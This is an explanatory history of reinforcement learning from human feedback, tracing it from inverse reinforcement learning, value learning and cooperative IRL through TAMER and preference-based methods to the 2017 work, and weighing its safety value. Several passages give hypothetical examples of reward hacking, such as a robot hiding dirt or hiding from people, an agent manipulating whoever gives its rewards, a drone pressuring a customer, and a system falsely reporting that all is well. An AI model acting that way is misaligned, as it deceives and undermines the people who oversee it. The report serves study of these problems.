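# How AI safety research led to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether it made AI safer

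## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is, and why its origins are disputed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system to produce behaviour that people judge to be good. Developers ask people to compare samples of what the system does, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the system to score well with that second model. This way, they do not have to write down in advance what counts as success. Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind brought the method into deep learning in 2017. Within about six years it was a standard step in making commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, and in 2026 it is one of several stages in training large language models.

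Some of the people who developed RLHF worried that advanced AI would pursue the wrong goals, and they saw the method as an early step towards preventing that. It also helped turn awkward text predictors into mass-market products. People still argue over whether the safety aim or the commercial use matters more.

### How a written reward goes wrong

In reinforcement learning (RL), a robot can learn to keep an office clean by trial and error, without an engineer programming its movements. The robot receives a number, called a reward, after each attempt, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. The rule that produces the rewards is the reward function. Researchers call the trained system a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action in each situation. Training looks for the policy that collects the most reward, regardless of anything else about the task.

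The engineer still has to write the reward function, and can base it only on what the robot's sensors measure. An obvious choice is to deduct a point for every patch of dirt in view of the camera. A policy that vacuums the floor scores well under this rule, but so does one that pushes the dirt under a rug or switches the camera off. If hiding dirt is quicker than removing it, training will favour hiding it.

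*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. In one case, the robot hides when people are around so that they can't tell it about new messes. The paper calls the general problem reward hacking, in which an easy solution fully satisfies the objective as written but defeats the designer's purpose. Changing the objective often just creates another loophole. The textbook section *Social Impact* points out that if the engineer rewards the robot for each mess it cleans, the robot may get the most reward by making messes to clean.

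This happens in practice too. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* described an agent that beat human players' scores at a video game by about 20 percent on average while playing in a way its designers had not intended. Such failures can happen because designers often cannot specify exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure.

An engineer who patches each fault in a reward on discovering it will still miss others. Amodei and colleagues considered a robot that knocks over a vase because it stands on the shortest route. A penalty for breaking vases fixes that case but doesn't protect the electrical sockets, the walls or anything else the engineer did not think to list. If the robot is rewarded only when the whole office is spotless, it has almost nothing to learn from at first, so engineers add smaller rewards along the way for behaviour that usually accompanies success.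 Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that these additions often make matters worse, because the robot can collect them without finishing the job.

### Learning the reward from people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that relies on people's ability to recognise good behaviour even when they cannot specify it. Most people could not define a clean table in terms of camera pixels and joint angles, for example, but they can recognise one. An older alternative was to have a person demonstrate the task, and then to copy the demonstration or infer a reward function from it. That demands more of people than judging the result does, and it fails when they cannot demonstrate the task, for instance with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human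 one.

The simplest version would have a person score everything the robot does. RL systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, however, and nobody can afford to watch all of it. RLHF gets round this in three steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** People look at two samples of the system's behaviour and say which they prefer. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of marks because they found them easier for people to give in some settings, and just as useful.
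2. **Fit a reward model.** The developers train a neural network to predict which of two samples a person would choose. The finished network, called the reward model, gives a score to any behaviour, including behaviour that no person has looked at.
3. **Train against it.** The developers run ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score where the hand-written reward used to be.

The developers can then repeat the process. The improved policy produces new behavior, people compare examples of it, and the developers update the reward model. In the 2017 experiments, gathering comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

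With RLHF, nobody has to anticipate that the cleaning robot might sweep dirt under a rug. A person who sees it do so in one clip will prefer the other clip, and the reward model is trained on that preference. But if the clip does not show the rug being lifted, the floor looks clean, and the person may prefer the robot that hid the dirt. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general point that the reward model learns what people approve of, and a policy can exploit any difference between that and what is actually good. The reward model is also an imperfect copy of people's approval, so beyond some point, raising its score makes real quality fall, an effect known as over-optimisation. Casper and colleagues claim that RLHF can reduce reward hacking, but only relative to rewards that engineers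 write by hand.

### Base models and two ways of training them further

Most discussion of RLHF now concerns language models. These start out as base models, which are trained only to predict text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and the continuation may not answer a question. Nathan Lambert illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and how the calendar numbers the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training that included RLHF, gave Bush's name and dates in office and then stopped.

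Both outputs contain the right name, so the further training did not have to teach the model that fact. It changed how the model responds to questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the original training was flawed because predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

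Developers can close some of that gap with supervised fine-tuning. They collect example questions with good answers, often written by people, and train the base model to imitate the answers word by word. RLHF instead uses answers that the model has produced itself. Here the policy is a rule for choosing the next word, and the reward model scores the complete response. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards one particular wording, whereas RLHF trains it on which of two responses is better, and so also on what to avoid. People can also rate an answer that they could not have written. But RLHF takes more computing, data and time than supervised fine-tuning, and is harder to get right.

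Most real systems use both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team, first fine-tuned their model on demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to people's rankings of its outputs, and then applied reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot, as in the example about the president, therefore measures the effect of all the further training at once. RLHF's own contribution is what it adds to a model that has already had good supervised fine-tuning, and people who disagree about the history often disagree about how much it adds.

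### What counts as RLHF

The method is older than its name. Christiano and colleagues described their 2017 work as learning from human preferences, and according to Kaufmann and colleagues, the term RLHF came later as an alternative to "preference-based reinforcement learning".

Use of the term has changed since. Casper and colleagues reserve it for methods that combine feedback, a reward model and the training of a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues apply it to any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of an RL system, though their survey concentrates on methods with a reward model, and they acknowledge that researchers do not agree on the boundaries. Lambert observes that in everyday use the term has come to cover several overlapping techniques, some of which train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

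A developer can have a model write many answers, ask people to rate them, and fine-tune the model on the highest-rated ones. Commenters under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) disagreed about whether this is a form of reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning with well-chosen examples. OpenAI had trained one of its commercial models in roughly this way, so how the method is classified affects which products count as evidence about RLHF.

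From here on, this report uses RLHF in its narrow sense, which is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a model fitted to human judgements. This excludes fine-tuning on highly rated answers. It also excludes two related methods that are now common: AI feedback, where an AI model does the judging, and verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check such as a known answer or a software test. The broad sense would cover almost everything that separates a chatbot from a base model, which would make RLHF look more important than it was.

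### Motive, effect and counterfactual impact

Arguments about this history tend to conflate the researchers' motives, the effects of their work, and how much it mattered who did it and when.

The motive is the easiest to document. On its first page, the 2017 paper gives two reasons for wanting to train systems on goals that are hard to specify. Doing so would widen the range of tasks open to deep RL, and it would be a significant step towards addressing concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems. For these concerns the paper cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others. Safety was therefore a stated motive from the start, alongside an engineering one, and those who think RLHF did harm mostly do not deny that its developers were worried about AI.

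The effect of RLHF is harder to classify, because safety researchers usually separate what AI systems can do, which they call capabilities, from whether the systems do what people want, and RLHF affects both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the safety rationale, which is that a model becomes more likely to give harmless answers if raters consistently reward them. It also notes that RLHF for helpfulness makes an erratic base model more usable. These are often the same change, since a model that reliably follows instructions is closer to what its users want and therefore easier to sell.

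Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. If one group publishes a technique in 2017 that another group would otherwise have published in 2019, the first group can take credit or blame for the two-year head start and its consequences, but not for everything anyone later did with the technique. Counterfactual impact also depends on the available substitutes. If developers without RLHF would have made nearly the same products by supervised fine-tuning, RLHF's commercial effect was small, even if no one else would ever have invented it.

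RLHF would count as a lasting gain for safety if the improvement in chatbots' behaviour held up as systems grew more capable, or if the work gave researchers something to build on, such as methods for supervising tasks that people cannot judge unaided. It would be mainly a contribution to capabilities if its chief result was to make language models profitable sooner, drawing in money and competitors, and if any company would have had to fix the same failures before selling a product. Either verdict depends on an estimate of what would have happened without RLHF. If others were about to do the same thing, its developers deserve less blame for speeding up AI, but also much less credit for the benefits, unless the early start helped safety research more than it helped the industry.

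Three positions recur:

- RLHF was a lasting gain for safety, because it fixed basic failures and gave researchers a working method from which to attack harder ones.
- RLHF was mainly a contribution to capabilities, because it made language models into successful products and so hastened the development of more dangerous systems.
- RLHF would soon have arrived anyway, because AI developers needed something like it and had the means to build it.

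A person can hold more than one of these views. Christiano argued in his 2023 post that the early work was valuable, and in the comments that someone was bound to do it eventually. The dispute continues. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo treats RLHF as a leading example of safety researchers advancing capabilities, and distrusts claims that someone else would have done it.

Some of the evidence on that last point predates the 2017 paper. Casper and colleagues trace RLHF back to revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert describes RLHF as drawing together several fields, including decision theory, control engineering and deep learning. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Christiano and colleagues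 acknowledged that others had already tried their basic approach, and presented their contribution as getting it to work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. Since two groups invented it independently, the idea would probably have survived without any one group. This is weaker evidence about when somebody would have scaled the idea up or tried it on language models, and most of the disagreement is about that timing, a matter of a few years.

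## Inferring human goals from behaviour, 1998 to 2016

The idea that a machine could learn its reward from people is older than RLHF. An early version inferred the reward from people's ordinary behaviour. For example, an observer who assumes that someone drives well can try to work out from their usual driving how much they care about speed, comfort or keeping away from pedestrians. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses RL, which starts from a reward function and finds behaviour. It began as a problem in machine learning, and people worried about advanced AI took it up more than a decade later.

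### From behaviour back to a reward

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. He cited studies of how bees forage, how songbirds learn to sing and when horses change gait. A biologist can see what these animals do, but not how they weigh one drawback against another. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave methods for solving the problem and named two uses for them, neither related to the safety of advanced AI. One was teaching machines skills from demonstrations, and the other was finding out what reward a natural system is pursuing.

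The Gradient's *Learning from humans* illustrates the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a self-driving car. An engineer who writes the reward by hand has to decide how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. IRL would estimate those weights from recordings of human drivers. The weights would also be more useful than a copy of the drivers' movements, because they would still apply when the traffic is different.

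Economists had long inferred preferences from choices. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single decisions, whereas IRL deals with sequences in which each action affects what the person can do next.

Ng and Russell described such a sequence as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. They assumed that the observer knows all of this and also knows what the person does in every state. Only the reward of each state is missing. They then proved that the person's behaviour is optimal for a list of rewards R if, and only if, the following holds for every alternative action *a*:

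(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P₁ is the table of probabilities for moving between states when the person acts as observed, and Pₐ is the same table for the alternative action. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total reward the person can expect from each state onwards by acting as usual. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ compares the expected reward from the states the usual action leads to with that from the states the alternative leads to. The condition therefore means that the person could never gain by trying another action once and then acting as usual again.

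### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a person makes either coffee or tea every morning, and an observer sees that it is always coffee. Each action leads to its own state. If the person sticks to coffee, they get the reward for coffee today plus the reward for coffee on every later day. If they have tea once and then go back to coffee, they get the reward for tea today plus the same later rewards. The later rewards cancel out, so the condition requires only that the reward for coffee is at least as high as the reward for tea.

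If a person chooses coffee over tea every morning, the choices imply only that coffee is worth at least as much to them as tea. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this inequality. Coffee could be worth 10 and tea 0, or coffee 1 and tea 0. The person could dislike both, with coffee at −5 and tea at −6. Both could also be worth 0, in which case the person has no preference and just happens to choose coffee. Watching for another year doesn't narrow the possibilities, because each morning's choice only repeats the same inequality.

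The differences matter once a robot has to act on what it has learned. If the coffee runs out and the effort of a trip to the shop subtracts 5 points, a robot that has learned 10 and 0 should go, while a robot that has learned 1 and 0 should make tea. With 0 and 0, it has no reason to do either. The all-zero solution exists for every IRL problem, because if nothing earns any reward, all behaviour is equally good. Ng and Russell called this ambiguity "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue in all their methods.

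To address this, they added their own preferences about what a reward should look like. Among the rewards that fit, they looked for one that makes the observed action beat the next best action by as much as possible, with a cap on the size of the rewards. They also penalised large rewards, which keeps the answer simple by pushing the reward in most states to exactly zero. A computer can solve this problem efficiently. But if the cap in the coffee example is 1, the widest gap puts coffee at 1 and tea at −1, the strongest dislike of tea that the cap allows. The real person may like tea nearly as much as coffee. The size of the gap comes from the researchers' rule, not the person's behaviour. If the penalty is too high, both rewards drop back to zero.

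### Matching an expert without finding the true reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine could learn to perform a task as well as an expert without identifying which of the many possible rewards was the true one. They pursued this because they had concluded, from their own work on robots and from talking to engineers in industry, that the difficulty of writing rewards by hand was a significant barrier to using RL more widely.

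They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. The observer knows the features but not the weights. The total reward for a way of driving depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates over time. If a human driver and a machine spend the same share of time in each lane, have the same number of collisions, and match on every other feature, they earn the same total reward whatever the weights are.

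The algorithm starts from a random policy and repeats two steps. It first finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses ordinary RL to train a new policy on the reward those weights define. It stops when no choice of weights, within a fixed limit on their size, gives the expert more than a small lead over all the policies found. A suitable random mixture of these policies then trails the expert by at most that small lead under the true weights, even though those weights remain unknown.

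Abbeel and Ng tried this on a simulated highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, such as driving carefully or hitting as many cars as possible, and the algorithm learned to imitate all five. In the careful style, both the human and the learned policy spent about 60 percent of the time in the right-hand lane and had almost no collisions.

The learned weights were less reliable than the learned driving. In one style, the driver kept to the middle lane and crashed into any cars in the way. The weights behind the learned policy gave collisions a small positive value, even though this driver was only meant to be indifferent to them. On another road, such weights could reward crashes that the driver never wanted. Abbeel and Ng had warned that their theory guaranteed nothing about the weights. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano, who later led the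 2017 work on learning from comparisons, interpreted what Abbeel and Ng call a reward function as a way of distinguishing the expert's behaviour from the machine's.

Another response to the ambiguity was to keep all the candidate reward functions. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions to give each one a probability. They again aimed to teach machines from demonstrations and to learn people's preferences as an end in itself.

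### Value learning as an answer to AI risk

Writers on AI risk arrived at a similar structure because of a different worry. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) begins by objecting to the use of reinforcement learning to build machines far more intelligent than people. People can try to reward such a machine only when it does what they want, but its goal is the reward itself. It has to do the task to get the reward while it is weak, but once it is powerful enough, it could manipulate whoever gives out the rewards. Dewey concluded that such machines would often work against human goals.

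In Dewey's account, whether a maximising machine has this problem depends on how it rates possible futures. A reward maximiser rates a future by the reward it will receive in that future, so it rates highly one in which it has seized control of its rewards. A machine can instead rate futures with a utility function, a rule that scores the whole course of events. If the rule is about delivering sandwiches, seizing control of a reward signal adds nothing to the score because it delivers no sandwiches. The objection assumes, however, that a system trained by RL makes plans to obtain reward. Training itself only makes rewarded actions more likely, and whether a trained policy goes on to plan in that way is a separate question.

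A utility function written by hand would bring back the original difficulty, that people cannot write down everything they care about. Dewey therefore proposed an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and learns about it as it goes, an approach known as value learning. The agent chooses the action *a* that gives the highest value of:

Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h)

Here *h* is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, from its beginning to some point in the future, and P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent now does *a*. U is one candidate utility function, and U(h) is its score for that history. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given all the evidence in *h*. The agent considers every possible history, scores each one with every candidate, and gives more weight to the candidates that the evidence in that history would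 support.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that is bringing a customer a sandwich and can fly to either their home or their workplace. Suppose the drone estimates a 70 percent chance that the customer wants it at home, and that a correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Flying straight to the home is worth 0.7 on average, and flying straight to the workplace 0.3. If the drone can ask first, and the delay takes 0.1 off the score, it will learn the right address and score 0.9 either way, so it should ask. No one had to program it to ask questions, because the formula already accounts for what the drone would know after hearing the answer.

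Dewey left it to the designers to decide what counts as evidence about the right utility function, and most of the difficulty lies in that decision. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied when an agent that learns its values has a reason to interfere with the learning process. For example, suppose a delivery drone asks a customer where to deliver and treats the customer's final answer as the truth. If the workplace is easier to reach, the drone may do better by pressing the customer to say "work". Armstrong described an agent that avoids this problem because it is indifferent to such changes in its own values.

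Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, compared value learning to recognising cats. Nobody can write a precise rule for finding a cat in a video, but programmers can train a system on labelled examples. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considered training a system in the same way on outcomes labelled by how good they are. One danger is that the examples leave something out. If they show happy people rated high and suffering people rated low, the system might learn to value anything human-shaped that looks happy, and fill the world with cheap mechanical dolls. Most people wouldn't think to include a doll with a low rating. Soares quoted Russell's 2014 warning that an optimiser will often push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme.

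Soares thought IRL might be a start on the problem, but that existing versions did not capture all of it. He described a person whose friend has to go into hiding. An AI system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and use the resources it saved to make the person's life nicer. A person who trusts the report may prefer what they see in the second case, but they would not if they knew what had happened. RLHF has the same weakness, as in the example of dirt hidden under a rug.

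### A robot that knows it is being taught

In 2016 the two lines of work came together at the University of California, Berkeley. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in using plain IRL to give a robot human values. The first is that a robot that copies a coffee drinker's reward function will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. This is easy to fix. The second, harder flaw is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently and ignores the robot. A person who wants to teach a robot to make coffee will instead slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

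"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) described the problem as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the game has no separate reward for teaching or learning.

The paper's example shows why behaving like an expert can be a poor way to teach. A person first makes two items, each of which can be a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If a staple is worth 0.51 to this person and a paperclip 0.49, an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns that the person prefers staples, but not by how much. Because the preference could be strong, it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If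 the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, they lose 0.02 at first, but the robot concludes that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot did better on all three of their measures after demonstrations designed to teach it than after expert ones. However, an algorithm played the human in these tests. The theory behind the best possible solution also assumes that both players can agree on a joint plan in advance, which the researchers accepted is clearly infeasible with real people.

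The motives behind this paper were mixed. It opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about giving machines the wrong purpose and refers to Bostrom on the long-term future of AI, but it also mentions self-driving cars and personal assistants. Its funding came partly from the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with risks from advanced technology, and partly from DARPA, the American military's research agency. Two of its four authors had long worked on IRL, Russell from the start and Pieter Abbeel since the 2004 paper. Dewey, Armstrong and Soares, by contrast, were writing about the dangers of very capable AI. The learned reward came from the earlier IRL work, so it would very likely have existed without any concern about AI risk. That concern gave researchers a reason to want a reward that captures human values in general, and it drew attention to the ways a capable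 system might exploit or tamper with what it is taught.

### Human error, and what RLHF kept

IRL has to allow for people's mistakes, which Ng and Russell had already listed as an important open problem. The usual approach is to assume that people are more likely to choose better options, but don't always do so. In the coffee example, the odds of choosing coffee over tea would be *e* raised to the power λ × (reward for coffee − reward for tea), where λ measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and when λ is large the person almost always chooses the drink with the higher reward.

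Suppose the person makes coffee on 73 percent of mornings. That fits a reward difference of 1 with λ at 1, but it fits a difference of 10 with λ at 0.1 equally well, which would mean the person strongly prefers coffee but is very careless. The behaviour determines only the product of the two numbers. To learn how much the person likes coffee, the observer has to know from another source how often the person makes mistakes.

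Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a simulated robot did best when it expected its teacher to be moderately competent. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfection could not tell many of the possible rewards apart. A follow-up paper, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), relaxed the assumption that the human is rational and solved larger versions of the game.

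Random slips are also easier to deal with than systematic errors. Someone who wrongly believes the coffee has run out will make tea every morning until they look in the cupboard, and an observer who doesn't know about the false belief will conclude that they prefer tea. In general, the observer can recognise a mistake only by knowing what the person was trying to do, which is what IRL was meant to find out.

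People cannot demonstrate some other tasks, such as controlling a many-jointed robot, but they can judge a machine's attempts, and those judgements are evidence of their goals. A separate group of researchers had been training machines on human ratings and comparisons since the early 2000s.

RLHF took from IRL the idea of fitting a reward function to evidence from people and then training a policy to maximise that reward. It still needs some model of human error, because people who compare two clips sometimes pick the worse one. But modelling errors in these comparisons is a narrower problem than explaining everything a person does, since the developers choose the question and know which options the person saw.

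RLHF dropped the attempt to recover a person's true values. It has no step for checking whether someone's preference rests on a false belief, as in the case of the friend in danger. It also leaves out the uncertainty that Dewey's agent and the Berkeley robot were meant to have, which would have given those systems their own reasons to stop and ask what people wanted. In RLHF, the developers decide when to collect more comparisons, and the policy trains on whatever score the reward model currently gives.

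## Training machines on human ratings and comparisons, 2001 to 2016

Some researchers asked people to judge a machine's behavior, rather than inferring goals from human behavior as others did. Most of them were building chat-room characters, game players and robots, and their papers give practical reasons for the work rather than fears about advanced AI. Between 2014 and 2016, Paul Christiano arrived at a similar design while looking for a way to keep very capable AI systems doing what people want.

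### A chat-room character that users could reward

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) described a program of the same name that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other, starting a word game or staying silent. Users could type a command to reward or punish it, and it also counted a typed hug as weak praise and a typed spanking as weak criticism. The researchers thought they couldn't write rules for when each action would please people, so they used ordinary RL to learn from the users' responses.

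Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, so at most about one action in twenty drew a response. Most users gave 20 responses or fewer, but one gave 594. That user loved roll calls, a word game, and the policy Cobot learned for them chose roll calls 99 percent of the time. For the great majority of users, Cobot learned almost no preference between the actions.

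The average reward, the usual measure of success in RL, fell during the experiment. Isbell and colleagues explained that users grew bored with things they had once enjoyed and that satisfied users stopped responding. Even the most dedicated trainers gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their tastes. If human responses are the reward, it cannot be used to distinguish satisfied users who have stopped responding from users who are absent.

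RL algorithms treat a reward as feedback on what the machine has just done, but Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people also gave rewards to encourage what they wanted a simulated robot to do next. When the researchers changed the robot so that people could guide it as well as reward it, it learned better on several measures.

### TAMER and the prediction of feedback

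Peter Stone, who had worked on Cobot, later developed a method with W. Bradley Knox that dealt with some of these problems. In *TAMER* (short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), Knox and Stone (2008) had the machine learn to predict a trainer's feedback and act on the predictions, so it could carry on after the trainer stopped responding. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) explained that they wanted machines to need fewer trials, since a self-driving car should not learn by crashing into barriers, and that they wanted people who could not program to be able to teach a machine.

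Their main test was the video game Tetris, in which the player fits falling pieces together to complete and clear horizontal lines. For each piece, the program went through four steps:

1. **List the options.** The program works out how each possible placement would change the board. It describes the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes.
2. **Predict the feedback.** It multiplies each change by a learned weight and adds up the results. The total is the feedback it expects from the trainer, and it chooses the placement with the highest total.
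3. **Wait for the trainer.** While the next piece falls, the trainer can press one key to approve of the last placement or another to disapprove. Pressing a key several times makes the feedback stronger.
4. **Correct the weights.** If the trainer pressed a key, the program changes each weight by α × (actual feedback − predicted feedback) × (change in that feature), where α is a small fixed number. If the trainer did nothing, the weights stay as they are.

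Suppose all the weights start at zero, α is 0.01, and the program places a piece that creates two holes. The trainer presses the disapproval key once, for a rating of −1. The program had predicted 0, so the error is −1 and the weight for holes becomes 0.01 × (−1) × 2 = −0.02. If nothing else on the board matters, the program now predicts −0.04 for a placement that creates two holes and 0 for one that creates none, so it avoids the holes.

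TAMER chooses the action it predicts will get the best immediate feedback, whereas ordinary RL also counts the rewards expected later. Knox and Stone reasoned that trainers already consider an action's later effects when they give feedback. In Tetris, for example, a trainer disapproves of a move that leaves a hole because the hole will cause trouble several pieces later, so the program does not have to work that out itself.

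Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained the program. Knox and Stone's instructions told them to expect a session of about 15 minutes. By the third game the program cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while the nearest rival in the comparison had reached 5. The rivals did far better in the end, and the best of them cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games of practice. Most of TAMER's trainers had given up by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve its play. Knox and Stone suspected that their learning rule was too simple or that the weighted sum was not flexible enough to represent what the trainers wanted.

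In faster tasks it is unclear which action a key press refers to. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press referred to something that had happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, and divided the credit evenly over that period. An action that fell wholly within it received 0.15 ÷ 0.4, or about 38 percent, of the credit. With 19 trainers, the program beat a conventional RL program tuned for fast learning. For the first five attempts it also beat one tuned for longer training, which then caught up.

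### Comparing whole demonstrations

Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the machine improved, so a move they praised at first might get no praise later. Comparisons avoid this problem because the trainer judges only which of two attempts is better. In 2011, two groups at the same conference in Athens presented methods for learning from comparisons.

One of the groups worked in France on swarm robotics, in which many simple robots act together. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, explained why both hand-written rewards and IRL were hard to use there. The goal concerns the swarm, so nobody knows what to reward a single robot for. Nor can a person demonstrate the task by taking the place of one robot in the swarm. A person can still watch the result and say whether it is better than the last one. The method repeats four steps:

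1. **Demonstrate.** The robot carries out a candidate policy.
2. **Rank.** A person compares the demonstration with earlier ones.
3. **Learn a score.** The program fits a scoring rule that agrees with the rankings as far as possible.
4. **Practise.** The program generates new policies and tries them out without the person. It then chooses one to demonstrate, favouring those that score well and differ from what the person has already seen.

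To score a demonstration, the program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into a set of typical situations and records the fraction of time the robot spent in each. The score is a weighted sum of these fractions. Suppose there are two situations, facing a wall and moving freely. One demonstration spends 70 percent of its time facing a wall and 30 percent moving freely, another does the reverse, and the person prefers the second. The program chooses the smallest weights that put the preferred demonstration at least one point ahead, which are −1.25 for facing a wall and +1.25 for moving freely. The two demonstrations then score −0.5 and +0.5. A new policy that moves freely 90 percent of the time would score +1, so the program can rate it as promising before the person has seen it.

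Akrour and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to cross a maze. It reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for a version that had to show the judge every candidate, because the learned score filtered out poor candidates. The judge was a program that always preferred the policy that got closer to the goal or reached it sooner, so the tests showed how few comparisons the method needed, but not how well it would work with human judges.

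A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, improved the choice of what to demonstrate next. Many scoring rules fit the rankings collected so far, and the value of a demonstration depends on which of them is right. They rated a candidate *u* by:

E[max(score of *u*, score of the best demonstration so far)]

E stands for the average over all the scoring rules that still fit. Suppose two equally likely rules remain, and the best demonstration so far scores 1 under both. One candidate would score 3 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Another would score 1.5 under both. Both candidates average 1.5, but the formula gives the first (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2 and the second only 1.5. The risky candidate is the better one to show because the program still has its previous best if the person dislikes the new one. Computing the formula exactly was impractical for a real robot, so Akrour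 and colleagues used an approximation.

They compared APRIL with IRL on two simulated tasks, Mountain Car and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient over 12 months. In the cancer task, a simulated expert preferred the treatment that ended with the lower total of tumour size and toxicity. IRL found the best policy in its second round on the cancer task and after seven rounds on average in Mountain Car. APRIL matched it after about 15 comparisons on both tasks, but IRL had started with an expert's demonstration, while APRIL had received only a judgement of "better" or "worse" for each comparison.

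The other group at the 2011 conference, based in Germany, ranked actions instead of whole policies (Cheng and colleagues, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, 2011). Their program tried each possible action in a given situation, then followed its current policy to the end, and learned which actions tended to lead to better results. Johannes Fürnkranz and the same colleagues published a fuller account in 2012. That year, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli had an expert compare short runs of two policies starting from the same situation. These runs were closer to the short clips that people compared in the 2017 work.

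### Why these methods stayed small

The methods had to learn from very little feedback. Akrour and colleagues thought a person could provide between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings, so the scoring rule had to be simple enough to learn from so few. TAMER's weighted sum also relied on features that earlier researchers had chosen for Tetris. Neither method could learn a person's preferences from raw images. The policies were small too. APRIL's were neural networks with 37 adjustable numbers for Mountain Car and 397 for the cancer task.

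A comparison of two long demonstrations also carries little information. If a robot crosses most of a maze neatly and then gets stuck, and the expert judges that demonstration the worse of the two, the robot cannot learn from the judgement which part was at fault. Akrour and colleagues recognised this and suggested learning which fragments of a demonstration the expert liked.

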